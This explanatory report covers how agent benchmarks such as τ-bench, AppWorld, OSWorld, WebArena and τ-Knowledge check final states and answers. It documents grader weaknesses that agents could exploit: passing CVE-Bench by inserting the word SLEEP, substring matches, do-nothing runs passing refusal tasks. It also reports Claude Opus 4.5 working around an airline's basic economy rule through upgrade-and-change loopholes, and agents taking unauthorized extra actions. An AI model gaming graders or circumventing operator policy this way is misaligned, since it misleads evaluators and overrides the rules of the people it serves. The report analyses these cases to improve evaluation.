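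But a high score doesn't rule out false passes. John Smith's account has three lines, and his task has one assertion, which checks only his phone's service. If the agent fixed his phone and also moved another line to a more expensive plan, the run would still pass.

### Testing for unexpected changes

*AppWorld*, a simulated set of nine everyday apps with more than 475 operations, deals with this problem by also testing what must not change. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) extends it to tasks in which the agent has to consult the user. Each task comes from a program with three parts: a setup that creates the starting state, a solution in code that completes the task, and an evaluation made up of tests. The tests compare the database before and after the run to verify that all expected changes happened and no unexpected ones did.

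In the earlier formula, AppWorld limits both R and A but doesn't have to make them equal. An agent that returns the right shirt passes however it found the order. If it also cancels a grocery delivery, it fails, even if the designer didn't anticipate that change. However, designers have to consider harmless side effects. If opening an email marks it as read, for example, they must allow that change or fail agents for reading the user's mail.

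The new tasks leave out information that only the user can supply. In one, the user wants to send a friend a workout note, but the notes app has two, "workout plan" and "workout motivation". In another, the user's brother has sent money for some shopping, but the amount doesn't match the items he listed. If the agent points this out, the user replies that the brother forgot to mention a shredder. The tests then require an order that includes the shredder.

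An agent can easily pick the right note by chance, though it is unlikely to order a shredder that way. Chen and colleagues therefore added a check that the agent asked the necessary questions. The language model playing the user has a short list of questions and answers. Each time the agent sends a message, the model decides which questions on the list the message matches before replying. The run passes only if the agent's messages have covered the whole list. Extra questions don't count against the agent, since some may be reasonable.

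Checking only the end state would have passed some runs in which the agent got no information from the simulated user. When Chen and colleagues made the simulated user refuse to reveal anything, an agent built on GPT-5.5 still passed the state tests on 12.8 percent of tasks. With all the answers supplied at the start, it passed 78.1 percent. In the normal setting, with the test for questions included, it passed 41.8 percent. That test relies on a language model to match questions correctly, so it is less certain than a database comparison. The simulated user seems fairly dependable, since Chen and colleagues manually reviewed 312 of its replies and found four wrong.

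As in telecom, the designers ran each task's solution to confirm that it passes all the tests. For these runs, they replaced the simulated user with the stored answers, so that a bad reply could not make a correct solution fail. The basic changes to AppWorld's tasks were made by hand, unlike those in telecom, and took about six hours each. The result is 516 tasks, 210 of which combine two or three kinds of gap.

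### Files, settings and live websites

AppWorld can compare the whole end state because its apps keep their data in one database. On a real computer, programs write logs, refresh caches and update timestamps while the agent works, so two correct runs rarely leave identical disks. *OSWorld*, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop inside a virtual machine, therefore checks only the parts of the system that a task concerns. Zhu and colleagues point out in their checklist for agent benchmarks that an agent could do extra harm in OSWorld without affecting its score.

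A check of this kind also has to locate what it tests. Some of OSWorld's browser tasks used live websites, and their checks located parts of a page by class name or by position in the page's HTML. Zhu and colleagues found in 2025 that changes to the websites' layouts, addresses and functions had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section. They estimate that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points in that section.

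That is about the largest loss possible, because 13 of 46 is 28 percent. The estimate implies that UI-TARS would have passed nearly all the broken tasks if they had worked. An agent that could solve half of them would have lost 14 points, so the loss is largest for agents that are good at the affected tasks. A revised edition of OSWorld, OSWorld-Verified, has since come out.

*WebArena*, a benchmark for agents that use websites, also checks selected parts of pages, but it avoids the problem by running its own copies of the sites, which stay the same from one year to the next. The simulated phone in τ²-bench and the apps in AppWorld have the same advantage.

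An assertion can also give the wrong result if it tests only a sign of success. In one type of attack in *CVE-Bench*, a cybersecurity benchmark, the agent has to make a website's database pause and learn about the database's contents from the delay. The grader searched the database log for the command SLEEP. But the command can appear in the log without the database having executed it, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its request. Zhu and colleagues report that this flaw inflated performance by 32.5 percent.

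Designers of personal-assistant benchmarks also have to decide where to look for the result. *STAGE-Claw* criticizes an earlier benchmark, *PinchBench*, for testing calendar scheduling with a generated calendar file. An agent can write a perfect file and still be unable to add the event to the calendar, for example because it lacks permission. *STAGE-Claw* instead gives the agent a real calendar, email, notes, reminders and file system. After the run, it takes a snapshot of them all, and a verification program compares the snapshot with the hidden ground truth. The extra realism seems to matter, since 95 percent of the non-passing runs included a missing, incomplete or misdirected write to one of these tools.

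STAGE-Claw relies mainly on language models to build its 40 tasks. One model writes the instructions, the environment, the ground truth and the verification program. Another rebuilds the environment twice to check that the result is the same, and confirms that a program can decide the score. Tasks went back for repair an average of 2.67 times, and each accepted task cost $35 to $40. Human annotators then checked the ground truth and whether the scoring agreed with it. This review is important because a model that misinterprets its own task can write both a wrong answer and a program that checks for that answer.

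STAGE-Claw uses a language model to grade a run only when the verification program crashes, times out or cannot read a field it needs. This fallback can keep an agent from failing because of a fault in the grading software, but a few verdicts may then depend on a model's judgement, so it would help to report how many. STAGE-Claw is also more lenient than the other benchmarks here. It gives up to 100 points per task and counts a score above 60 as a pass, so an agent can pass with part of the work missing or wrong.

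### Three rules for comparing states

Zhu and colleagues' checklist has three rules for benchmarks that compare an agent's final state with a correct one. Their verdicts on three benchmarks reflect the trade between identity and assertions:

| Rule | τ-bench | WebArena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ground truth includes every state that a successful agent could reach | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The check covers irrelevant parts of the state as well as relevant ones | Yes | No | No |
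| The ground truth is complex enough that trivial changes will not match it | No | Yes | Yes |

The verdict on τ-bench under "every state" is generous because it assumes that each task has only one correct final database, which isn't true of the shop tasks with ambiguous credit card instructions. Assertions make the "every state" rule easier to satisfy, as the two-fault phone task shows. The customer may have restarted the phone or changed its Wi-Fi settings along the way, but any final state passes as long as service and data work, so the designer doesn't need to list every acceptable state.

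OSWorld falls short on the rule about irrelevant parts. An agent that changes a browser setting as asked, but also deletes a folder of photographs, can still pass. Comparing the whole disk would fail nearly every agent, but the designer could at least compare the user's documents before and after the task, much as AppWorld compares its database.

τ-bench breaks the rule about trivial changes because some of its tasks require no change at all. The two workout notes in AppWorld-UL are a milder case. An agent that attaches one at random will be right half the time, and the final state will be identical to that of an agent that asked. More assertions about the email would not help. The designer can put twenty notes in the app, which cuts the chance of a lucky guess to 5 percent, or test whether the agent asked, as Chen and colleagues do.

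## How are the agent's answers to the user checked?

ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the documentation of a corrected web benchmark, gives an example of an online shop that had 7 successful orders in February 2023 and 5 in March. Suppose the shop's manager asks an agent for the March figure. Because the task only asks for information, the database stays the same whether the agent replies "5", replies "7" or says nothing. Even a thorough check of the end state therefore cannot distinguish the right answer from a wrong one.

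The grader has to check the text of the agent's answer. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious web chores, uses the three text checks from the original WebArena, which test whether the reply equals the reference, contains it, or means the same thing according to a language model. Other benchmarks give the agent a form to fill in, check whether statements about the whole conversation are true, or list facts that the agent must find.

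### Matching strings

An exact match passes a reply only if it is identical to the reference. If the reference is "5", the replies "5 orders" and "five" fail, although the manager would accept either. Designers can reduce these failures by stating the format in the task, for example "answer with a number only". Zhu and colleagues regard a reply that ignores a stated format as a true failure. This is reasonable if another program will read the answer, but less so for a message to a customer.

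An exact-match check can also pass an agent that made a mistake. The shop had 5 successful orders in May too, so an agent that reads the May row by mistake still gives the right number. No check of the reply alone can catch this, but the designer can make such a coincidence unlikely by asking for all five months at once.

A substring match only requires the reference to occur somewhere in the reply. If the reference is "5", the reply "There were 5 successful orders in March" passes, but so do the wrong answers "There were 15" and "It certainly wasn't 5". The correct answer "five" fails. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a computer-use agent, reports that 176 WebArena tasks use this check and 45 require an exact match.

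τ-bench's check of the agent's messages is a plain substring test too. The strings for Mei Davis, "54.04" and "41.64", are too distinctive to turn up by accident, and Zhu and colleagues credit the benchmark with choosing short strings that tolerate almost any wording around them. The test still ignores what the wording means. Suppose the agent quotes both amounts correctly, makes the return, and ends with "You'll get $45.04 back." The right amount occurred earlier, so the run passes with a false final message.

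Short reference answers are much weaker checks. Zhu and colleagues mention tasks that only require the agent's answer to contain a text such as "4". An agent could pass such a task by reading back an order number like Mei's, W2890441, because it contains that digit.

### Does WebArena overstate or understate success?

Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's answer checks overstate performance by 1.4 to 5.2 percent, for two reasons. First, the substring match only checks that the reply contains the reference answer, so an agent can add irrelevant or wrong information and still pass. Second, some tasks have no valid answer, and their reference is "N/A". The agent should say that the request is impossible, but the language model that judges these replies also accepts an empty one, so an agent that crashed gets the same credit as one that searched and correctly found nothing.

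The checks also reject some correct answers. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Of the 23 runs from WebArena, five (21.7 percent) were correct. In one of these, the agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five such posts, but the grader rejected its answer.

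With only 23 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 10 to 42 percent. Even so, the effect could be larger than the overstatement. If an agent scores 40 percent and 21.7 percent of its failures were recorded wrongly, correcting them would raise the score by 13 points. But we can't tell from this whether WebArena's scores are too low overall, because Dong and colleagues sampled only recorded failures and so could not find false passes.

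Answer matching is not always this harsh. AssistantBench also compares replies with a reference answer, but none of its 23 sampled failures was a correct run that the grader had rejected. Five of the failures were broken tasks, because the benchmark's questions require the live web. One agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and then a CAPTCHA from another.

### Corrected versions of WebArena

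The Surfer 2 paper reports a manual review of WebArena that corrected 71 tasks. One reference answer was "24 orders" when the right number was 21, so an agent that counted correctly would have failed. The review also standardized date formats and replaced some specific details, such as web domains, with flexible placeholders. Corrections like these make scores more accurate but harder to compare with scores on the original tasks.

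*WebArena Verified*, a 2025 workshop paper, presents a more thorough revision that audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions, and replaced the text checks with a structured answer. The agent now fills in a small form with the type of work it did, a status, and the data it found. For the monthly order counts, the form contains five pairs of a month and a number. The grader converts each value to a standard form according to its type, so "Jan" and "January" become the same month, and then compares the values with the reference.

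| | Original WebArena | WebArena Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer | Free text | Named fields |
| Comparison | Exact match, substring or language model | Fixed rules for dates, currencies, web addresses and other types |
| Impossible task | "N/A" | A specific status, such as "not found" or "permission denied" |
| Evidence of what the agent did | Final web address and selected parts of the page | Recorded network traffic |

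Researchers can use the recorded traffic to grade old runs again without restarting the websites. The form can also expose some false passes. ServiceNow describes an agent that should retrieve data but only opens the page that contains it. The original benchmark checked only the page, so it passed such a run, while the new version fails it because the agent reports the wrong type of work.

The same field can cause a useful run to fail. An agent that returns all five monthly counts but labels its work "navigate" instead of "retrieve" fails, even though the manager has the right numbers. Poor work can also pass a check of a structured answer. On an impossible task, an agent that gives up after one careless search may report "not found" and match the reference.

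The revision reduced false negatives by about 11 percent for the one agent tested in the paper. The reduction may be larger or smaller for other agents, depending on how they word their answers. The revised benchmark is currently used, though not always in full. *Web$hell* (2026), which presents a single interface for agents' web access, reports results on 789 of the 812 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 need could not be downloaded. The benchmark also has a smaller set of hard tasks, with 137 tasks in the paper and 258 in the later documentation, so a score on that set is hard to interpret without knowing the version.

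Structured answers suit agents that report to other programs. They are less suitable for customer service, where a customer like Dana reads the agent's message. An agent could enter the correct refund of 36.00 in the form but tell her to expect $40, and a grader that checks only the form would pass it.

### Judges that compare meanings

A language-model judge gets the question, the reference answer and the agent's reply, and decides whether the reply means the same as the reference. It can accept "five", "5 orders" and "a handful, five to be exact" without anyone listing these phrases in advance. It can also grade answers with no standard form, such as an explanation of why the customer can't have a refund, where matching strings or fields is of little use.

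But a judge can miss a plain factual error. Zhu and colleagues describe a WebArena task that asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes, but the judge accepted an answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which adds up to 53. A string comparison with "63" would have rejected it. A judge may also reject a good answer because it contains more than the reference. If the agent replies that 5 of the 8 orders placed in March went through, the judge might think the 8 contradicts the reference.

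Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's accuracy, self-consistency and agreement with people before relying on it. In their main text, they criticize WebArena for using a judge without validation, but in their detailed assessment they credit it with measuring the judge's accuracy. Either way, average accuracy on ordinary answers might not reveal that the judge accepts empty ones.

Agreement with people can also look better than it is. Suppose people grade 100 replies and find 80 right and 20 wrong, and a judge passes 78 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. It agrees with the people on 90 replies, which sounds good, but it passes 40 percent of the wrong answers. If another agent answers only 20 percent of the questions correctly, this judge will give it a score of

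0.2 × 0.975 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.515.

The score is more than twice the agent's true success rate. Benchmarks should therefore report how often the judge passes wrong answers and how often it fails right ones, not just how often it agrees with people.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* used two language models to judge whether 19,390 messages from simulated users were consistent with what those users had been told to say. Two people then reviewed 120 of the messages. They largely confirmed the models' favourable verdicts but confirmed the unfavourable ones much less often. A grader that wrongly rejected agents' answers in the same way would fail many good runs.

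Dong and colleagues also used two language models, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, to label the 150 failed runs in their audit. The models disagreed on 74 of them, either about whether the failure was genuine or about its cause. Many of these disagreements may be about the cause, since there were nine categories to choose from. People reviewed all 74, as well as 30 runs on which the models agreed. This takes less work than having people grade every run, and reviewing some of the agreed labels tests whether the models are right when they agree.

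### Why Thinkingbox uses a judge for only 30 tasks

Thinkingbox limits the use of judges because their verdicts can vary from one run to the next. Only 30 of its 507 tasks have a written rubric as well as the database check. Half of these are hotel tasks and half are internal support tasks at the bank.

These 30 tasks need a rubric because the database doesn't record everything the agent has to get right. If an agent reveals a hotel's confidential classification but otherwise does the job properly, the database is still correct. Other tasks require the agent to explain that a policy limits what it can do for the user. A substring match would be unreliable in both cases, since the agent can disclose a secret or explain a restriction in many different words.

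The judge is GPT-5.4-mini, which also simulates the users. If it wrongly passed or failed three of the 30 tasks, the overall score would change by only 0.6 percentage points.

This choice means that the grader ignores the final message in the other 477 tasks, so an agent can make the right refund, tell the customer the wrong amount, and pass. The developers acknowledge this and say their scores measure correct results in the database, not accurate communication. A fixed check could catch some of these errors without a judge. In refund tasks, for example, the grader could require the final message to contain the exact amount. This would catch an omitted amount, but not every misleading sentence around a correct one.

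### Statements about the whole conversation

A reference answer specifies what the agent should say, but some requirements concern the whole conversation. The natural-language assertions in τ²-bench can cover these because they apply to the full history of the episode, which Barres and colleagues define as all messages, tool calls and their results. The grader can then consider the information the agent had when it replied, as well as its final message.

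With assertions, a benchmark can check requirements that have no reference string, including things the agent should not do. For example, "The agent did not promise a refund" is easy to write as an assertion, but a list of forbidden phrases would never be complete.

The wording of an assertion leaves more to interpretation than a reference answer does. Suppose the assertion is "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue", and a customer has no signal because airplane mode is on. An agent might list six possible causes, including airplane mode, and then transfer him to a human. A lenient grader could count this as a diagnosis. Another agent might ask him to check the status bar, switch off airplane mode and confirm that the signal is back, without ever saying what was wrong. A strict grader could fail this agent even though it fixed the problem.

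More specific assertions reduce this problem. An assertion such as "Before suggesting a repair, the agent told the customer that airplane mode was on" is less ambiguous, but agents that solve the customer's problem another way will fail it.

### Facts that survive a change of tools

References can also become outdated when the simulated business changes. Suppose an agent has to find out what Dana paid for her kettle. At first it needs three calls to find her account, list her orders and read the right one. Later the shop adds a tool that returns a customer's purchase history in one call. A reference that lists the original three calls would now fail an agent for using the new tool, even though the correct answer is still $40.

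In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) use this idea in ProEvolve, a system that produces successive versions of a simulated business. It represents the business as a graph whose nodes are kinds of information, such as a customer's ID or an order's contents. The links include the tools that lead from one node to another. A new version can add a capability, such as paying in instalments, add a shortcut between existing kinds of information, or remove a tool. The system then updates the code and data to match.

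The graph also supplies the reference:

1. ProEvolve selects a connected part of the graph and creates a task that needs the information in it.
2. It works through the task and records which facts each tool call reveals.
3. It divides the task into stages, each with an instruction for the simulated user and the minimal set of facts that the agent needs.
4. During the test, a program looks for these facts in the tools' results and the agent's replies. The simulated user moves on once the agent has obtained and used them, and otherwise asks for clarification.

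If a task has T stages and s_t is 1 when the agent satisfies stage t and 0 otherwise, the score is

C = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_T) / T.

An agent that completes three of four stages gets 0.75, but a τ-bench agent that leaves out one required piece of information gets 0. The clarifications also give the agent another chance within a stage, so the two kinds of score are not comparable.

ProEvolve produced 200 versions of an online shop with 3,000 tasks. GPT-5 scored 0.56 in the original shop, 0.77 after ProEvolve added shortcuts, and 0.45 after it removed tools. After the removal, GPT-5 made an average of 20.6 tool calls per task, up from 8.1, partly because it kept trying tools that no longer existed. Comparing its calls with fixed reference calls would have mixed these effects with failures caused by an outdated reference. Some of the score differences may still come from the tasks, because ProEvolve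 generates new ones for each version.

The facts can change too. If the shop corrects the price of Dana's kettle to $45, the reference needs updating, however the agent looks up the price. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by deriving the facts from the version that the agent will use. Their criterion, like an assertion about the end state, doesn't limit what else the agent does, so a task that gives the agent write tools also needs a check of the database.

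## How is the correct outcome fixed when a policy governs the request?

In a service domain, the correct outcome is what the policy allows, which may differ from what the customer asks for. Suppose a customer of τ-bench's airline wants to change the flight on reservation JK9O19. Before writing the target state, the annotator has to work out what an employee following the airline's rules would do.

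### Deriving the outcome from one rule

The derivation starts from three things:

- Facts: the database lists JK9O19 as a basic economy ticket, booked less than 24 hours ago.
- Rules: the airline doesn't change flights on basic economy tickets, but it lets any customer cancel within 24 hours of booking.
- Preference: the customer would like another flight. When the agent explains the rule and offers to cancel the ticket and book a new one, the customer decides just to cancel.

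The target state is therefore a cancelled reservation with no new booking, although the customer asked for neither at the start. Changing any one of the inputs can change the target:

| Change to the example | Target state |
|---|---|
| None | JK9O19 cancelled |
| The customer accepts the offer of a new booking | JK9O19 cancelled, new reservation added |
| The ticket is 13 days old and has no insurance | Database unchanged |
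| The ticket is ordinary economy | JK9O19 has the new flight |

Let s be the initial state of the database and P(s) the set of end states that the policy permits from s. The correct outcome is the state in P(s) that the customer likes best. P(s) normally includes s itself, because the agent may leave the database unchanged. If the customer accepts no other state in P(s), the correct outcome is s.

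The hard part is knowing everything in P(s). For instance, the third row of the table is correct only if no other rule gives the customer a way to change or cancel an old basic economy ticket.

### Rules in the tools and rules in the text

If a tool enforces one of the airline's rules in code, no agent can reach the state that rule forbids. A request that the agent should refuse therefore tests the agent only if the tool would have carried it out.

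Enforcing rules in the tools also helps catch mistakes in the reference. The reference writes run through the same tools, so a reference that breaks an enforced rule causes an error that the annotator will notice. If a rule exists only in the policy document and the agent has to apply it, breaking it causes no error. For example, Cuadron and colleagues found a reference that sends a customer a $150 certificate against the airline's policy, and the tool allows it.

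### Refusal tasks

In a refusal task, the policy forbids what the customer wants, so the target state is the unchanged database. Emma Kim's request to cancel her flight, described earlier, is one example. SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a demonstration of software that enforces policies, describes several more from τ²-bench. One customer claims to have booked this morning, but the record shows a booking 13 days old. Another lies about having insurance. A third wants to cancel because of a friend's birthday, which the insurance doesn't cover.

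In a refusal task, the target is an unchanged database, so an agent matches it even if it does nothing or leaves the database unchanged for the wrong reason. The reference is also harder to verify than in an ordinary task, where the annotator can replay the intended route to confirm that it works. Replay cannot establish that no permitted route leads to anything the customer would accept. If the annotator overlooks a single combination of rules, the reference is wrong, or at least debatable.

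Two careful readers may also draw different conclusions from the same policy. In one τ-bench task, a customer who wants to cancel says that the airline already approved it by phone. In the original reference, the agent looks up his reservation and changes nothing. In the corrected version by Cuadron and colleagues, the agent cancels the ticket, on the grounds that it should act on the earlier approval. An agent that doubts the customer therefore passes under the original reference and fails under the corrected one. The original seems easier to defend, since customers in other tasks lie about their bookings and the agent has no record of the call.

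### How Claude Opus 4.5 got around the basic economy rule

The best-known dispute over a refusal task involves Claude Opus 4.5, a language model that Anthropic released in November 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports the model's behavior on τ²-bench's airline tasks. In some of these, customers wanted to change basic economy flights and the benchmark expected a refusal, but Opus 4.5 looked for and found two ways to help them.

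The first was to cancel the reservation and book a new one with the dates the customer wanted. The model reasoned that this was not a "modification", the word used in the policy.

The second used the rules on cabin class. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, but it lets passengers move to another cabin, and it allows flight changes in the other cabins. The agent could therefore proceed as follows:

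1. Upgrade the ticket from basic economy to economy, with the customer paying the difference.
2. Change the flights, which the policy allows for an economy ticket.
3. Optionally, move the ticket back down to basic economy.

The model's written reasoning shows that it considered the rules before acting. In one run, the reasoning placed the upgrade first and the change second, and concluded, "This would be within policy!" In another, where a simulated customer needed to reschedule after a death in the family, the reasoning included "This is heartbreaking". Anthropic attributes the behavior to empathy with customers in difficulty. Nobody had instructed the model to look for loopholes, and the behavior appeared in several versions during development.

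The benchmark scored these runs as failures because its reference outcome was an outright refusal, which leaves the database unchanged. Any run that changed the reservation therefore failed, however good the argument for the change.

Anthropic credits the model with close reading and helpfulness, but also describes a gap between following the letter of an instruction and its spirit. It advises companies to write policies that rule out the unwanted result as well as particular methods of reaching it. When Anthropic tried this by stating that the policy was meant to prevent any path to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that the failures came from how the model interpreted the rule rather than from an inability to follow one.

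Anthropic also corrected the airline tasks and submitted its fixes to the benchmark's developers. The effect on its own models was large:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% | 14.9 |

Opus 4.5 scores no higher than Sonnet 4.5 on the original tasks but 10 points higher on the corrected ones. The loopholes can't account for all of Opus 4.5's gain, because the corrections also addressed other faults in the tasks and the grading, and Opus 4.1 gained almost as much. Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow a policy. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but anyone can check that the rules are ambiguous.

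### The letter of the rule and its purpose

Read literally, the basic economy rule applies to each action separately, so the result is permitted if the policy permits every write when the agent makes it. The rule can also be read by its purpose, in which case it applies to the whole sequence, and a customer who starts with a basic economy ticket should not end up on a different flight.

There are good arguments for the literal reading. The policy expressly allows cabin upgrades, and a customer who pays for one has bought a ticket that includes the right to change flights. The airline gets the higher fare. An agent that doesn't mention this option may also be withholding something the customer is entitled to.

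The optional third step, moving back to basic economy, is harder to justify. It leaves the customer with the same kind of ticket as before but different flights, which the rule appears to forbid. If the airline also refunds the fare difference, the restriction has cost the customer nothing. One could therefore reasonably accept an upgrade that the customer keeps but reject one that the customer reverses after changing flights.

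An agent may cancel and rebook only if the customer is allowed to cancel. For JK9O19, the agent openly offers to do this, and the offer is correct because the booking is less than 24 hours old. If the ticket were two weeks old and had no insurance, cancelling it would be an ordinary policy violation, not a loophole.

Cuadron and colleagues accept both kinds of route in their audit of the original τ-bench. In Task 14, a customer with a basic economy ticket wants a nonstop flight. The auditors summarize the policy as requiring an upgrade to economy before the change, and they list two correct sequences. One makes two updates and switches to the nonstop flight in the second, while the other switches in a single update. Their only complaint about the original reference was that it accepted just one sequence. In Task 4, the original and corrected references both cancel a reservation and book another.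 In Task 22, the auditors have the agent upgrade a ticket to business class so that the customer can cancel it.

So within one family of benchmarks, upgrading and then changing the flight is the right answer in one task and a failure in others. The customer's preferences could explain the difference. If the policy permits the upgrade, refusal is correct only for a customer who won't pay for one, and the simulated user's instruction has to include that. The annotator could also add the upgraded reservation as a second acceptable end state, or reword the policy as Anthropic did. Rewording gives the clearest verdict, but the task then tests whether an agent obeys an explicit ban instead of how it interprets an incomplete policy, and companies' real policies are often incomplete.

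### Policies that the agent has to find

In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent receives the whole policy at the start. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated bank, τ-Banking, whose rules are spread over 698 documents totaling about 195,000 tokens. Each task depends on an average of 18.6 documents. The agent starts with 14 tools, and another 51 appear only in the documents, so an agent that doesn't find the right document can't make the write that document describes.

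The correct outcome still follows from facts, rules and preferences. For example, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the card's rules and recent transactions require the agent to cancel it. The order of the steps can also matter. One customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, and the agent must request the higher limit first because the bank automatically rejects it while a dispute is pending.

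With so many documents, a forgotten rule could easily permit a second outcome. Shi and colleagues reduced this risk by starting from a structured list of the bank's products, with their fees, rates and limits, and having language models turn it into articles. A program can then search the list to confirm, for example, that only one savings account meets all of a customer's conditions. Two reviewers who hadn't written the task also checked its final state and worked through at least one solution by hand. After the main experiments, the team rechecked all the agents' runs for shortcuts and loopholes.

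The success rates in March 2026 depended heavily on how the agent got the documents:

| Access to the documents | Success rate | Model |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 2% | Average of all models |
| All 698 at once | About 12% | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro |
| The agent searches for them | 25.5% | GPT-5.2 |
| Only the necessary documents, supplied in advance | 39.7% | Claude Opus 4.5 |

The 2 percent comes from two of the 97 tasks. Those two test whether the agent avoids inventing information. In the other tasks, agents evidently can't guess the bank's rules from general knowledge.

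The best agent failed 60 percent of the tasks even when it had the documents, so finding them is only part of the difficulty. Shi and colleagues used language models to explain and group the failures of all the agents. About 23 percent involved poor searches or unfounded assumptions, and 14.5 percent involved products whose terms affect one another. In another 4 percent, the agent trusted the customer too much. In one such task, the customer says that the bank has approved all the disputes and asks for the money, and many agents paid it even though the bank's system showed a dispute still under review.

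Scores have since risen. Sierra's later update on the benchmark, *τ-knowledge*, gives GPT-5.5 a success rate of 37.4 percent and a pass^4 of 20.6 percent, up from 9.3 percent for the best model at launch. Qwen3.8 Max now has the highest score, 51.3 percent, on the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a ranking by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 are less than a point behind. The two sources use different set-ups, so small differences between their scores mean little. Still, the best agents that search for the rules now do better than March's best agent did when it was given the right documents.

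Sierra also notes that many models do everything the task requires and then do something the customer never authorized, such as filing a fraud dispute in addition to ordering a replacement card. These runs fail when the check compares whole databases. The policy and the customer's wishes together determine where the agent should stop, even if an extra step may look helpful.

### Using the policy itself as the reference

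A benchmark can also test directly whether the agent broke any rules, instead of deriving a single outcome. *R2A-Sales* (Qin and Zhao, 2026) does this for sales agents in three invented Chinese-language businesses, which sell software, household energy and vocational training. It divides the policy into 24 "policy atoms", which are rules that can be tested separately. Each atom specifies when the rule applies, what the agent must and must not do, and whether a violation is serious enough to fail the whole run. Qin and Zhao froze the rules before the tests.

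The agent has six tools, including ones for sending material and registering a customer's interest. The environment holds each call and carries it out only if it passes checks, such as whether the customer has consented. The environment also keeps a ledger of what happened that the agent can't edit. If the agent tries to register someone who hasn't consented, the call fails and the ledger records a violation. If it claims to have sent a brochure but no call sent one, the agent gets no credit for the claim.

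A run passes if it reaches a safe ending without a serious violation and clears a filter for echoed text. The ending can be a sale, but properly closing the conversation after a customer declines also counts, so different conversations and results can pass.

Each scenario also has a matching single question, which gives the model the same rule and facts and asks it to respond to one request. Eight models answered 89.9 to 99.1 percent of these questions correctly but passed only 3.0 to 17.3 percent of the conversations. In one pair, GPT-5 mini correctly distinguished a confirmed tuition price from unverified fees on the question. In the conversation, it offered once more to check the list of fees after the customer asked it to stop selling, and the benchmark recorded this as selling after a refusal.

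The gap overstates how often the agents broke rules, because a conversation also fails if it reaches the six-turn limit without a proper ending, even when the agent did nothing wrong. Qin and Zhao don't claim to have shown that every scenario is solvable. The results come from 19 cases, each in 48 versions that differ in wording and similar details, and most of the models were small or older. In all 19 cases the policy forbids the tempting action or attaches conditions to it, so the results also can't show whether an agent would refuse a sale that the policy allows.

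Even after the rules are frozen, the language model that grades the run has to decide how to apply them. The rules classify selling after a refusal as serious, but the grader first has to decide whether the agent was selling. An offer to check a list of fees could be a sales tactic or a last courtesy. With a target state, the annotator settles such questions once, before the test, whereas this grader has to settle many of them in every run.

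### When doing nothing is the right answer

Other benchmarks require evidence that the agent had a reason to refuse. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs every task in which the agent should hold back with a nearly identical one in which it should act. The two differ in one respect, such as a missing detail in the request, a conflicting record or a tool that fails. The agent gets credit for the pair only if it handles both correctly.

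An agent that always refuses or always acts scores zero under this rule. An agent that ignores the task and acts at random with probability p gets both halves right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

For tasks that call for a change, the grader checks both the agent's writes and its final message. Liu and colleagues describe a customer who wants to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels the flight, finds no suitable seat, and reports that it couldn't rebook. The message reads like a sensible refusal, but checking the writes reveals that the customer now has no flight. The grader also checks the message to catch agents that stop without explanation, since holding back counts only if the agent explicitly refuses or asks for clarification.

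The benchmark has 263 pairs, half of which ask for a change and half for information. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of the pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50 percent. The "act" half is fairly lenient because it checks whether the agent went ahead with the important writes, not whether it did the whole job well.

Language models wrote all the tasks, and a second model tried to find counterexamples to each claim that the agent should hold back. Such a search might have found the cabin upgrade in the airline tasks. It can't prove that there is no permitted way to fulfill the request, but it is better than relying on the person or model that wrote the task to notice one. Three human reviewers each rated 94 to 98 percent of 100 sampled pairs as well designed.

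*From Evidence to Action* also requires an agent to investigate before it declines. Its benchmark includes 175 cases of "investigated non-action", in which the agent passes only if it looks up the facts that justify holding back and then makes no change. An agent would fail if it did not look up the booking date before turning away the airline customer who claims to have booked this morning. The ten combinations of model and agent software passed between 34.3 and 72.6 percent of these cases. The agent may gather its evidence by any route, but the designer has to decide in advance which facts are needed, and that decision again depends on how the designer reads the policy.

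## Can an agent pass without doing the task?

An agent that correctly refuses to cancel a flight leaves the database unchanged, so a check of the final database state would also pass a program that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues measured how many τ-bench tasks such a program can pass in the study behind their checklist for agent benchmarks.

"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" collected 17 benchmarks that large AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025 or that had won conference awards. It examined ten of these in detail, choosing popular ones with public code that cover a range of abilities. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, meaning the grader's verdict could be wrong, and seven had flaws in task validity, meaning success didn't reliably reflect ability. All ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

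According to the item-by-item assessments, five benchmarks had both kinds of flaw, and only Cybench, a set of security exercises, had neither. These counts don't measure how serious the flaws are. MLE-bench is among the seven with flawed task validity only because its prompt doesn't name the versions of tools such as Python. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent can score 100 percent without completing any task.

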